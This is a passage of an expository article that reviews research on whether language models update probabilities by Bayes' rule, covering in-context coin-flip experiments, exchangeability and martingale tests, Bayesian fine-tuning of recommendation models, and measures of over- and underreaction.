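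Each request was a separate conversation. In some, the model had to give the probability of the conclusion before it received the new sentence, and in others afterwards. Either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that" introduced the sentence. The model gave either a single probability or five estimates with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. The plan had 23,400 trials across 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and a particular means of access.

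Jhang's main measure was directional movement, the average of the rise after a strengthening sentence and the fall after a weakening one. Since both start from the same prior, movement is half the gap between the two posteriors. On average, every configuration's answers moved in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The table gives six of the configurations. "Extreme" answers are those of 5% or less, or 95% or more.

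| Model | Movement, single answer | Reduction with "someone said" | Extreme answers: single | Extreme answers: five estimates | Change in movement with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (run locally) | 18.6 | 2.0 | 30% | 4% | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 42% | 5% | −13.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 14% | 4% | −2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 25% | 14% | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 24% | 18% | +0.5 |
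| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 | 32% | 23% | −3.7 |

Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. It also reduced movement in 14 of them, and OLMo-2's response to the evidence fell by about two thirds. When asked for a single answer, the two small local models often repeated the same number after the new sentence. When asked for five estimates, they nearly always moved, but much more often in the wrong direction.

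The size and direction of the measured update also depend on how the researcher combines the estimates. In one case, the new sentence placed a woman using a computer at a counter in an Apple store. Gemma 4 26B's most heavily weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%. The weighted average fell from 50% to 33%, while the plain average rose from 20% to 37%. The same replies therefore show a large update, a modest one or one in the wrong direction, depending on the method. The weighted average is the natural choice if the weights are probabilities, but OLMo-2's weights added up to roughly 1 in fewer than a third of its replies.

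"Someone said" significantly reduced movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, all but gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A smaller response to hearsay can be rational, since the speaker may be wrong. But "someone said" also produced more movements in the wrong direction in all seven configurations where Jhang compares the two wordings on this, which simple discounting wouldn't explain. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people say "someone said" when they doubt a claim. The study used only one version of each wording, so the result may not hold for a named or trusted source.

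More reasoning made little difference here, perhaps because these problems contain no numbers to put into a formula. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers moved 1.7 points further at high effort than at low effort.

The experiment can't show how far the models should have moved, because the dataset labels only the direction of each update. The 7.9 points that Qwen3-8B lost could mean that it overreacted less or that it underreacted more. Calculating an evidence weight also requires the starting probability, not just the number of points moved. Asking models about Edwards's urns in both the single-answer and five-estimate formats would show which format brings c closer to 1.

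## Learning from draws inside the prompt

In Edwards's problem, the subject knows what both urns contain and has to work out which one is in use. An experimenter can instead leave out the contents, list some draws, and ask the subject to infer the proportion of red chips from them. Language models do something similar when they learn a pattern from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

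### An urn with unknown contents

With an unknown urn, every proportion of red chips from 0 to 100% is a separate hypothesis. The usual Bayesian solution describes the prior with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They work like imaginary red and blue chips that the subject has already seen. After r red and s blue draws, the subject adds the real chips to the imaginary ones, and

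probability that the next chip is red = (α + r) / (α + β + r + s)

If α and β are both 1, every proportion is equally likely at the start. After eight red and four blue chips, the probability that the next chip is red is then 9/14, or 64%. Someone who knows that the urn is one of Edwards's two would be 97% sure that 70% of its chips are red, so they would put the probability at 69%.

Each new chip matters less than the one before. The first red chip raises the probability from 50% to 67%, but a red thirteenth chip raises it only from 64% to 67%.

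The sum of α and β determines how firmly the subject holds the starting belief. Subjects with α = 7 and β = 3 or with α = 70 and β = 30 both begin at 70%, but after ten blue chips in a row, the first is at 35% and the second at 64%. Measuring the strength of a belief therefore requires seeing how it responds to evidence, because a single prediction isn't enough. Since there are infinitely many hypotheses instead of two, researchers compare a model's predictions with the formula instead of estimating c and d.

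There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to approximate Bayesian updating on draws in the prompt. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that the predictor with the lowest average error over a mixture of tasks is the Bayesian one, which adapts to each task as fast as possible on average. Training on varied text should push a model toward this predictor, but the prior it acquires will reflect what people write about coins and urns rather than how they behave when tossed or drawn from.

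### Coin flips in the prompt

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to add up to 1. The models could not write out any calculations before answering.

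Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-trained models matched the stated figure somewhat better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

Listing actual flips worked much better. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips brought them closer still, though a gap remained even after 100. Larger models had no clear advantage. In a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was generally worse at using the flips than the smaller ones.

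To find out how far back the models count, Gupta and colleagues changed the coin halfway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that does so 25% of the time. They then fitted a version of the beta formula in which old flips fade:

new count of heads = γ × old count of heads + 1 if the flip is heads

The count of tails follows the same rule. With γ = 1, all flips count equally, as in the ordinary formula. With γ below 1, a flip followed by k others has weight γᵏ. In a long sequence, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which measures the model's memory. The latest flip alone accounts for a share of 1 − γ in the prediction.

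| Model | Best-fitting γ | Memory, in flips | Share of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 9% |

Instruction training shortened the memory of Llama and Gemma but lengthened Mistral's.

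The table doesn't fit well with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most deviations come from poor priors rather than faulty updates. Under the fading rule, the prior fades along with the old flips, so with a γ of 0.47 only 2% of it is left after five flips. Any error later in the sequence must come from the updating. They also call the discount slight, but a model with an effective memory of two flips is discounting heavily.

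Giving older flips less weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because the coin changed. Someone who counted all 100 flips equally would end up estimating the chance of heads at about 50%, although the current coin lands on heads only 25% of the time. Giving older flips less weight is an error only if the model had good reason to think the coin stayed the same.

*BayesBench* (2026) kept the coin constant. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues showed 100 flips to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compared the predictions with the beta formula, starting from α = β = 1. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Small models also gave visibly different predictions when the flips arrived one per turn instead of all in one prompt. *BayesBench* calls the agreement that Gupta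 and colleagues found "highly circumstantial".

Some of the overshooting may come from the wording of the question. The prompt was "Predict the next flip", with heads and tails as options. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be answering correctly. Asking for the proportion of heads would show whether its belief is also extreme.

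Another of their tasks tests learning about a source separately from predicting what it will do next. The models saw up to 50 film ratings by one user, with the titles hidden, and had to say which of four types the user belonged to and how the user would rate another film. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement with Bayes' rule and 100 is none, the smallest Llama scored 61 on the user's type and 28 on the rating. The largest was closer to Bayes' rule on the type, at 45, but further from it on the rating, at 53. Some gap was unavoidable because the prompt gave the models only average ratings for each type, whereas the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions, but that can't explain why the larger model had the larger gap on ratings.

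### Whether the order of the draws matters

If a coin never changes, the order of the flips carries no information. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. The beta formula has this property. Starting from α = β = 1, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and the probability of tails, heads, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, also 1/12. With γ = 0.5 and the same start, the fading rule gives the first sequence a probability of 4.7% and the second 7.8%, so it lacks this property.

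Exchangeability matters because, by de Finetti's theorem, a predictor whose predictions for an endless sequence are exchangeable behaves exactly as if it had a prior over the possible sources and updated it by Bayes' rule. This holds even if nobody has built a prior into the predictor or found one inside it. But *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) stresses that the theorem applies to a language model only if the model's predictions are exchangeable.

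Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) were early to test this, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They checked a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average when it adds draws it generated itself, since those draws contain no new information. After eight red and four blue chips, for example, the beta formula gives red a probability of 9/14. A generated red chip would raise this to 10/15 and a generated blue one would lower it to 9/15, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 9/14.

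Falck and colleagues use the example of a clinical trial to show why this matters. A drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the predictions drift, the forecast for a patient depends on whether the model fills in that patient first or last, even though the order is arbitrary.

In their main experiment, Falck and colleagues showed 50 draws of 0 or 1 to models including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had each model continue the sequence many times. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further draws, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they drifted more often over 100 draws. In a second experiment with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version about symptoms and disease. The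 researchers also found that uncertainty shrank more slowly than it should have in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as the models saw more data, and that GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction in those models, but the long sequences are a harsh test because small errors accumulate, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, so they gave the short sequences more weight. But passing the test would not have proved that a model is Bayesian. The fading rule passes it for any γ because the imagined heads and tails still balance out, even though the rule's predictions depend on the order of the flips.

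In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) later accepted that order affects predictions, but measured how much accuracy is lost as a result. They measured the loss in bits, on a scale where giving each side of a fair coin a 50% chance loses 1 bit per flip. After 256 draws of 0 or 1, Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.020 bits more than a Bayesian would, and the 14B model lost 0.011 bits more. The two models' probabilities were off by an average of three to four percentage points.

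After 256 draws, the observed frequency is almost identical to the Bayesian answer, so a model that just repeats it would also do well. Chlon and colleagues therefore tested shorter sequences. After four draws, frequency counting is a poor strategy because it gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't appeared yet. The Qwen models' predictions at that point were much closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency. This shows that the models allow for unseen outcomes, but because the predictions were averaged over many orders of the same draws, the comparison hides the effect of order that Falck and colleagues objected to.

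Chlon and colleagues traced the effect of order to positional encoding, the part of a network that records each token's position in the text. Resetting the positions within each example in Qwen2.5 7B reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold and made the predictions only slightly worse. The effect vanished in small networks they trained without positional encoding. A general-purpose model still needs this information, because most text can't be understood without word order.

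In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary questions by having Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the text with a few answers from separate conversations reduced the early drift, and so did further training. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The model may settle just because it is copying its own earlier answers, and a stable belief can still be wrong.

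### Teaching a model to update

The unknown source can also be a person, as in the film-rating task. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) replaced the urn with a simulated traveller whose preferences the model didn't know. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learned which one the traveller wanted. The simulated travellers had 624 possible sets of preferences. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

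They compared the models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely, applies Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommends the best flight given its updated beliefs. They also trained some of the models further, one version to imitate an "oracle" that always recommends the flight the traveller wants, and the other to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. Random guessing is right 33% of the time.

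| Share of correct recommendations | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the oracle | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds produced a meaningful improvement. These models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether models trained to reason at length would do better.

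Training a model on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training it on an oracle's correct answers, although the Assistant is wrong 42% of the time after one round. Qiu and colleagues had expected that imitating the Assistant's best guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain. The oracle recommends flights that the evidence so far can't justify, so a model that imitates it is trained to guess beyond the evidence.

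The skill carried over to other tasks. Bayesian training raised Gemma's accuracy at choosing hotels after five rounds from 37% to 66%, while oracle training raised it to 53%. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, for which nobody could write down a full Bayesian solution, Bayesian training raised accuracy from 54% to 73% and oracle training raised it to 61%. The shopping result is the stronger evidence of transfer because the hotel task has nearly the same structure as the flight task. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, Bayesian training beat oracle training on the shopping task by only three percentage points.

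When 500 real people played the traveller, the untrained models did well from the first round but did not improve. Most people prefer cheaper flights, and Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. A model can therefore score well without updating if it guesses what the average traveller wants, and only its improvement from round to round shows what it has learned about a particular traveller.

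### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model can imitate a Bayesian's recommendations without reaching them in the same way. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Qiu and colleagues' models. They set four increasingly strict requirements: a model should act like a Bayesian, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs when it chooses, and turn them into choices in the right way.

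The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant matched the Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the oracle. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either model, so both pass a simple test of exchangeability. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice over its third.

To find the beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could read the traveller's likely preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. To test whether the recommendations depended on these beliefs, they mixed in activity typical of a different belief, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed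 when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% on this test, where chance is 50%. The oracle-trained model scored 52%, so its recommendations hardly depended on the beliefs the probes had found.

For the fourth requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the Assistant's exact formula to choose a flight from the beliefs that the probes read out. This raised agreement with the Assistant by only two points for the Bayesian-trained model and by nine for the oracle-trained one. The Bayesian-trained model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors came from errors in those beliefs. However, the interventions worked only when they covered eight layers and 33 tokens at once, and the researchers do not go so far as to call the model a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

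### Choosing which urn to draw from

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), subjects choose their own evidence, whereas a flight assistant has to learn from whatever choices it is shown. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The subject presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then has to name the biased one.

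These contents are known, so the arithmetic is similar to that for a described urn. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. One green therefore cancels nearly three reds. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one, which leads to the right answer 67.8% of the time.

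The 46 people who completed the experiment were right about 61% of the time, on a par with the best model, GPT-5 mini. Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how often each subject would have been right if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. This separates losses due to poor sampling from losses due to poor inference:

| Percentage points lost | Sampling | Inference |
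|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight models with extended reasoning, average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The models chose worse evidence than people did but drew better conclusions from what they collected. Extended reasoning reduced the models' inference losses by 10.9 points but their sampling losses by only 3.0. A model can therefore work out which button is most probable and still fail to press it when looking for more evidence.

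Guiomar and colleagues also estimated how subjects weighted early and late evidence, much as Gupta and colleagues did with γ. The best performers weighted all rounds about equally, and extended reasoning generally moved models closer to equal weighting. In one 15-round game, the evidence favored button C until around round 11, then shifted to button A. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b switched to A when it reasoned at length but stayed with C when it reasoned briefly.

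### Updating or recalculating

A model that solves Grether's cages may only be applying a formula from its training data to numbers in the prompt. The coin experiments are harder to explain that way. The prompt states no proportion, the sequence is random, and the model has to answer with its next token, so the flips must have changed the prediction. Chlon and colleagues could read the number of draws and of 1s from the activity of two models almost perfectly. When they copied the activity carrying these counts from one prompt into another in Qwen2.5 7B, the second prompt's prediction moved 85% to 88% of the way to the first's. This is good evidence that the model learns from the draws. The test would not show this if the model could write before it answers, because it could then count the flips, add one to the heads and two to the total, and divide, applying a formula as it can with a described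 urn.

A person usually updates by revising an existing belief, but a language model can recompute its prediction from the whole prompt before every answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by restricting which parts of the text could influence each other inside the Bayesian-trained model. When the model could only pass a belief along from round to round, its agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at the end, agreement fell to 68%. The model therefore seems to rely more on gathering the evidence at once than on revising a running belief.

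Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether a model updates a running estimate after each draw or recomputes it from all the draws, so predictions alone can't distinguish the two methods while every draw remains in the prompt. An experimenter could delete the earlier draws and leave only the model's own summary of its belief. A summary of "64% red" would not be enough, because the size of the next update depends on how many draws came before. After twelve draws, a red chip should raise the estimate by about two points and a blue one should lower it by about four, but after a thousand draws neither should move it noticeably.

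## Testing updates when no correct answer is given

Outside urn problems, evidence rarely comes with stated likelihoods, and sensible people can disagree about how strong it is. Researchers can still check whether a subject's beliefs are consistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues treat consistency as a precondition for reading a model's answers as posteriors. They ask models about future political and economic events and look for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, a model that gives an event a probability of 60% and its opposite 50% would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together pay out only $1.

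That contradiction is between beliefs held at the same time. To test an update, researchers can compare a subject's posterior with the one that follows from the subject's own prior and likelihoods, as Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards did with undergraduates in 1968. Researchers can also record just the subject's beliefs over time and check whether the direction of the changes was predictable.

### A model's own likelihoods

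In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues measured all three quantities with token probabilities. One of their examples is about favourite novelists, and it works as follows:

1. The prompt ends with "My favourite author is". The probability that the model continues with "Jane Austen", divided by the probability of "William Shakespeare", gives the prior odds.
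2. A separate prompt says that the favourite author is Jane Austen and ends with "I prefer reading". The researchers record the probability of "social observers", then do the same for Shakespeare. The ratio is the model's own likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the expected update.
3. A third prompt puts the preference for social observers first and then asks for the author, which gives the posterior odds.
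4. The log posterior odds minus the log prior odds is the observed update.
5. The correlation between expected and observed updates, over many authors, topics and pieces of evidence, is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

Suppose a model gives Austen 4% and Shakespeare 8%, so the prior odds are 0.5, and it assigns "social observers" three times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare. Once the model has seen that phrase, the posterior odds should be 1.5. If it then gives Austen 6% and Shakespeare 8%, the odds are only 0.75. The expected update in log odds is log 3, or 1.10, and the observed update is log 1.5, or 0.41, so the model moved 37% as far as its own likelihoods imply it should.

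A model that always moved 37% as far as Bayes' rule requires would still have a correlation coefficient of 1, because scaling every update by the same factor doesn't change a correlation. The gradient, which is the slope of the observed updates on the expected ones, measures their relative size. It is an evidence weight c calculated from the model's own likelihoods, and Bayes' rule requires it to be 1.

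Imran and colleagues used 6,460 combinations from ten topics. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of five families:

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
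| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

Imran and colleagues found that the coefficient rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters across all the models they tested, with a correlation of 0.906. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier study measured the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions.

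Every model updated too little, and Imran and colleagues say they don't know why. Their one clue is that the gradient was lower when the evidence was less probable text, and the phrases they used as evidence were much less probable than the names. One possible reason is that the probability of an unusual phrase depends on many arbitrary details of wording that have nothing to do with the author. These details add noise to the expected updates, which are on the horizontal axis, and noise in that variable flattens a regression line.

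If the errors are random and independent, the true gradient lies between the measured gradient and the measured gradient divided by the square of the correlation. For the larger Llama model, the upper limit is 0.457/0.739², or 0.84. This limit is below 1 for eight of the ten models in the table, all except the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models. Random noise could therefore explain much of the shortfall in the larger models, but not all of it.

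None of the models had more than about 15 billion parameters or had been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not carry over to larger or instruction-trained models.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, extended the coefficient to instruction-trained models, including Llama 3.1 70B. In one of their games, the opponent is one of two types, and the prompt states how often each type plays A or B. The game has the same structure as an urn problem, and the likelihoods come from its rules rather than from the model. The researchers measured beliefs both by asking the model and by training linear probes to predict the opponent's type from the network's internal activity. In early rounds, the probed beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than the stated ones, and Llama's gradient was about 1. The gradient later fell below 1, and by round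 10 the coefficient for the probed beliefs was less than half its initial value. The early gradient of about 1 may partly result from the method, since a probe trained on the true answers learns to give well-calibrated probabilities.

### Pilots, flight attendants and infinite likelihood ratios

Researchers can also ask a model for its likelihoods directly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) does this in repeating a 2019 experiment by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji. A man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The subject estimates the probability that the man is the pilot, learns that the man (or the woman) recently spoke to air traffic control, and estimates it again. The subject also estimates what percentage of pilots and of flight attendants of that person's sex speak to air traffic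 control. Researchers can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior implied by the subject's own estimates.

Suppose a subject is 75% sure that the man is the pilot, then learns that the woman spoke to air traffic control. If the subject thinks 99% of female pilots and 1% of female flight attendants do so, the likelihood ratio is 99 and the subject should now be 97% sure that the woman is the pilot. If the subject says 0% for flight attendants, the ratio is infinite and the subject should be 100% sure, whatever the prior.

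The models nearly always answered 0%. Over 840 sessions each, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were infinite. Most of their posteriors were at least 95%, and Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models performed the task accurately, despite statistically significant deviations. But these results are weak evidence of how the models update, because an infinite likelihood ratio overwhelms any prior, so the answers can't show whether the models used theirs. The evidence weight, c, doesn't help either, since it is zero for any answer below 100%.

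The order of the questions also affected the answers. In a similar scenario about a doctor and a nurse, one of whom had performed surgery, Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 sessions where it stated the likelihoods first. When it stated them last, its median posterior was 95%. Asking for everything in one conversation therefore partly measures whether a model stays consistent with what it has just written, so Filbry and colleagues treat coherence within a single chat as a weaker requirement.

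The models' likelihoods also cast doubt on the "hypocrisy" in the paper's title. After the airline questions, the models were told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that someone had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this person as unfair and inaccurate, which Vitali and Banaji see as condemning the models' own use of base rates. But in the hospital scenario, the same models had answered in at least 99% of trials that no nurses perform surgery. If no nurses do, both people are certainly doctors and the statement is wrong. Evidence that is reasonably common in both jobs, such as speaking a second language, would make a better test, because the likelihood ratio would be finite and the prior would still matter.

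### Why a Bayesian can't predict the next update

The other approach needs no likelihoods. Suppose that the current probability of a hypothesis H is P(H), and that the next piece of evidence, e, can take several forms. The average posterior, weighted by how probable each form is, is

Σ P(e) × P(H given e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The average posterior therefore equals the prior. This is the martingale property, which Falck and colleagues tested on draws that a model had generated itself. For beliefs, it means that Bayesians can't expect to become more confident in a particular hypothesis, because if they expected to, they should already be more confident. They can predict the size of an update, for instance that it will be small when little evidence is left, but not its direction.

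With Edwards's urns, a Bayesian who has seen one red chip is 70% sure of the mostly red urn. The next chip has a 58% chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) of being red, which would raise that belief to 84%, and a 42% chance of being blue, which would lower it to 50%. The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by these chances, is exactly 70% before rounding.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test that needs nothing but a series of probabilities. If p is the probability before an update and q the probability after it, then

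movement = (q − p)²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Subtracting the second line from the first and simplifying gives the excess movement:

excess movement = (2p − 1)(p − q)

For a Bayesian, p − q is zero on average, so excess movement is too. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain. If they don't, their excess movement is positive, because their beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%.

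The next table applies this to subjects who have seen one red chip and are, correctly, 70% sure that the urn is the mostly red one. They differ only in how they handle the second chip. The last three columns are averages over the second chip's two possible colors, red and blue.

| How the subject updates | After red | After blue | Average belief | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
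| Bayes' rule | 84% | 50% | 70% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Evidence counts double (c = 2) | 93% | 30% | 66% | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Evidence counts half (c = 0.5) | 78% | 60% | 71% | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Ignores the prior (d = 0) | 70% | 30% | 53% | 0.067 | 0 |
| Prior counts double (d = 2) | 93% | 70% | 83% | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| Both count half (c = d = 0.5) | 70% | 50% | 62% | 0.017 | −0.017 |

Overweighting the evidence and neglecting the prior both produce excess movement, so finding excess movement doesn't show which error caused it. The test is much more sensitive to some errors than to others. Halving the evidence weight shifts the average belief by less than one point, while ignoring the prior shifts it by 17 points. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of twenty signals that were each right 75% of the time, a c of 0.75 produced 27% less movement than uncertainty reduction, and a d of 0.75 produced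 144% more.

The excess-movement test misses some errors. When p is 50%, 2p − 1 is zero, so excess movement is zero wherever the belief goes next. Edwards's problem starts at 50%, so the test would not detect the underinference in its usual answer of 70% or 80%. It also misses the error when a subject ignores a piece of evidence completely, because a belief that doesn't change has no movement and no uncertainty reduction.

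Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly passed the test overall, but only because overreaction early in the events offset underreaction later.

### Predicting updates from priors

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a regression instead:

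change in belief = constant + M × prior belief

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move back from the extremes.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and rated how strongly the model believed the claim at that point. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, a belief of 90% gains about four percentage points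 more per step than a belief of 50%. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

In the forecasting experiments, combinations with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. This correlation doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors, but it suggests the score measures something that matters.

The result could also reflect writing style. Writers often begin cautiously and end with a firm conclusion. If a model had settled on its answer at the start and only its wording became firmer, the judge would record a belief growing more extreme, and the score would be positive. The study also gave the models no new outside evidence during their reasoning, so it tested whether reasoning alone strengthened their views, not how they responded to data.

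### Overreaction to laboratory results

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke and colleagues showed five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results of each batch of experiments the models proposed. The judge in this study estimated how likely a model thought each ingredient, such as a chemical in a reaction, was to be in the best combination.

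Besides the excess movement, the updates had a negative slope on the priors, the opposite of entrenchment. Both patterns held at every step, whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave only their properties or disguised the task as a choice among cars, trees and animals. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones, which suggests the first results replaced most of the initial belief.

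Measurement noise could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's belief stays at 70%, but the judge reads it as 80% once and 60% the next time. High readings tend to be followed by lower ones and low readings by higher ones, so a stable belief looks like overreaction. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian with noisy readings and got a slope of −0.035. To correct for this, they related each change to the reading one step earlier, whose error doesn't affect the change. The simulated slope was then 0.002, close to the true value of zero, while the real models still overreacted. The study by He and colleagues made no such correction, but independent noise lowers the slope, so it would have made any entrenchment look weaker.

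The correction works only for random errors. If the judge consistently exaggerated the models' confidence, the models would seem to retreat from extreme beliefs they never held. Akke and colleagues found that the measured beliefs were overconfident, but couldn't tell whether the judge or the models were responsible. They found the same overreaction when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models proposed, but this method may also exaggerate confidence, because a model that slightly prefers one ingredient may include it in most of its proposals.

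### Too little movement and too much

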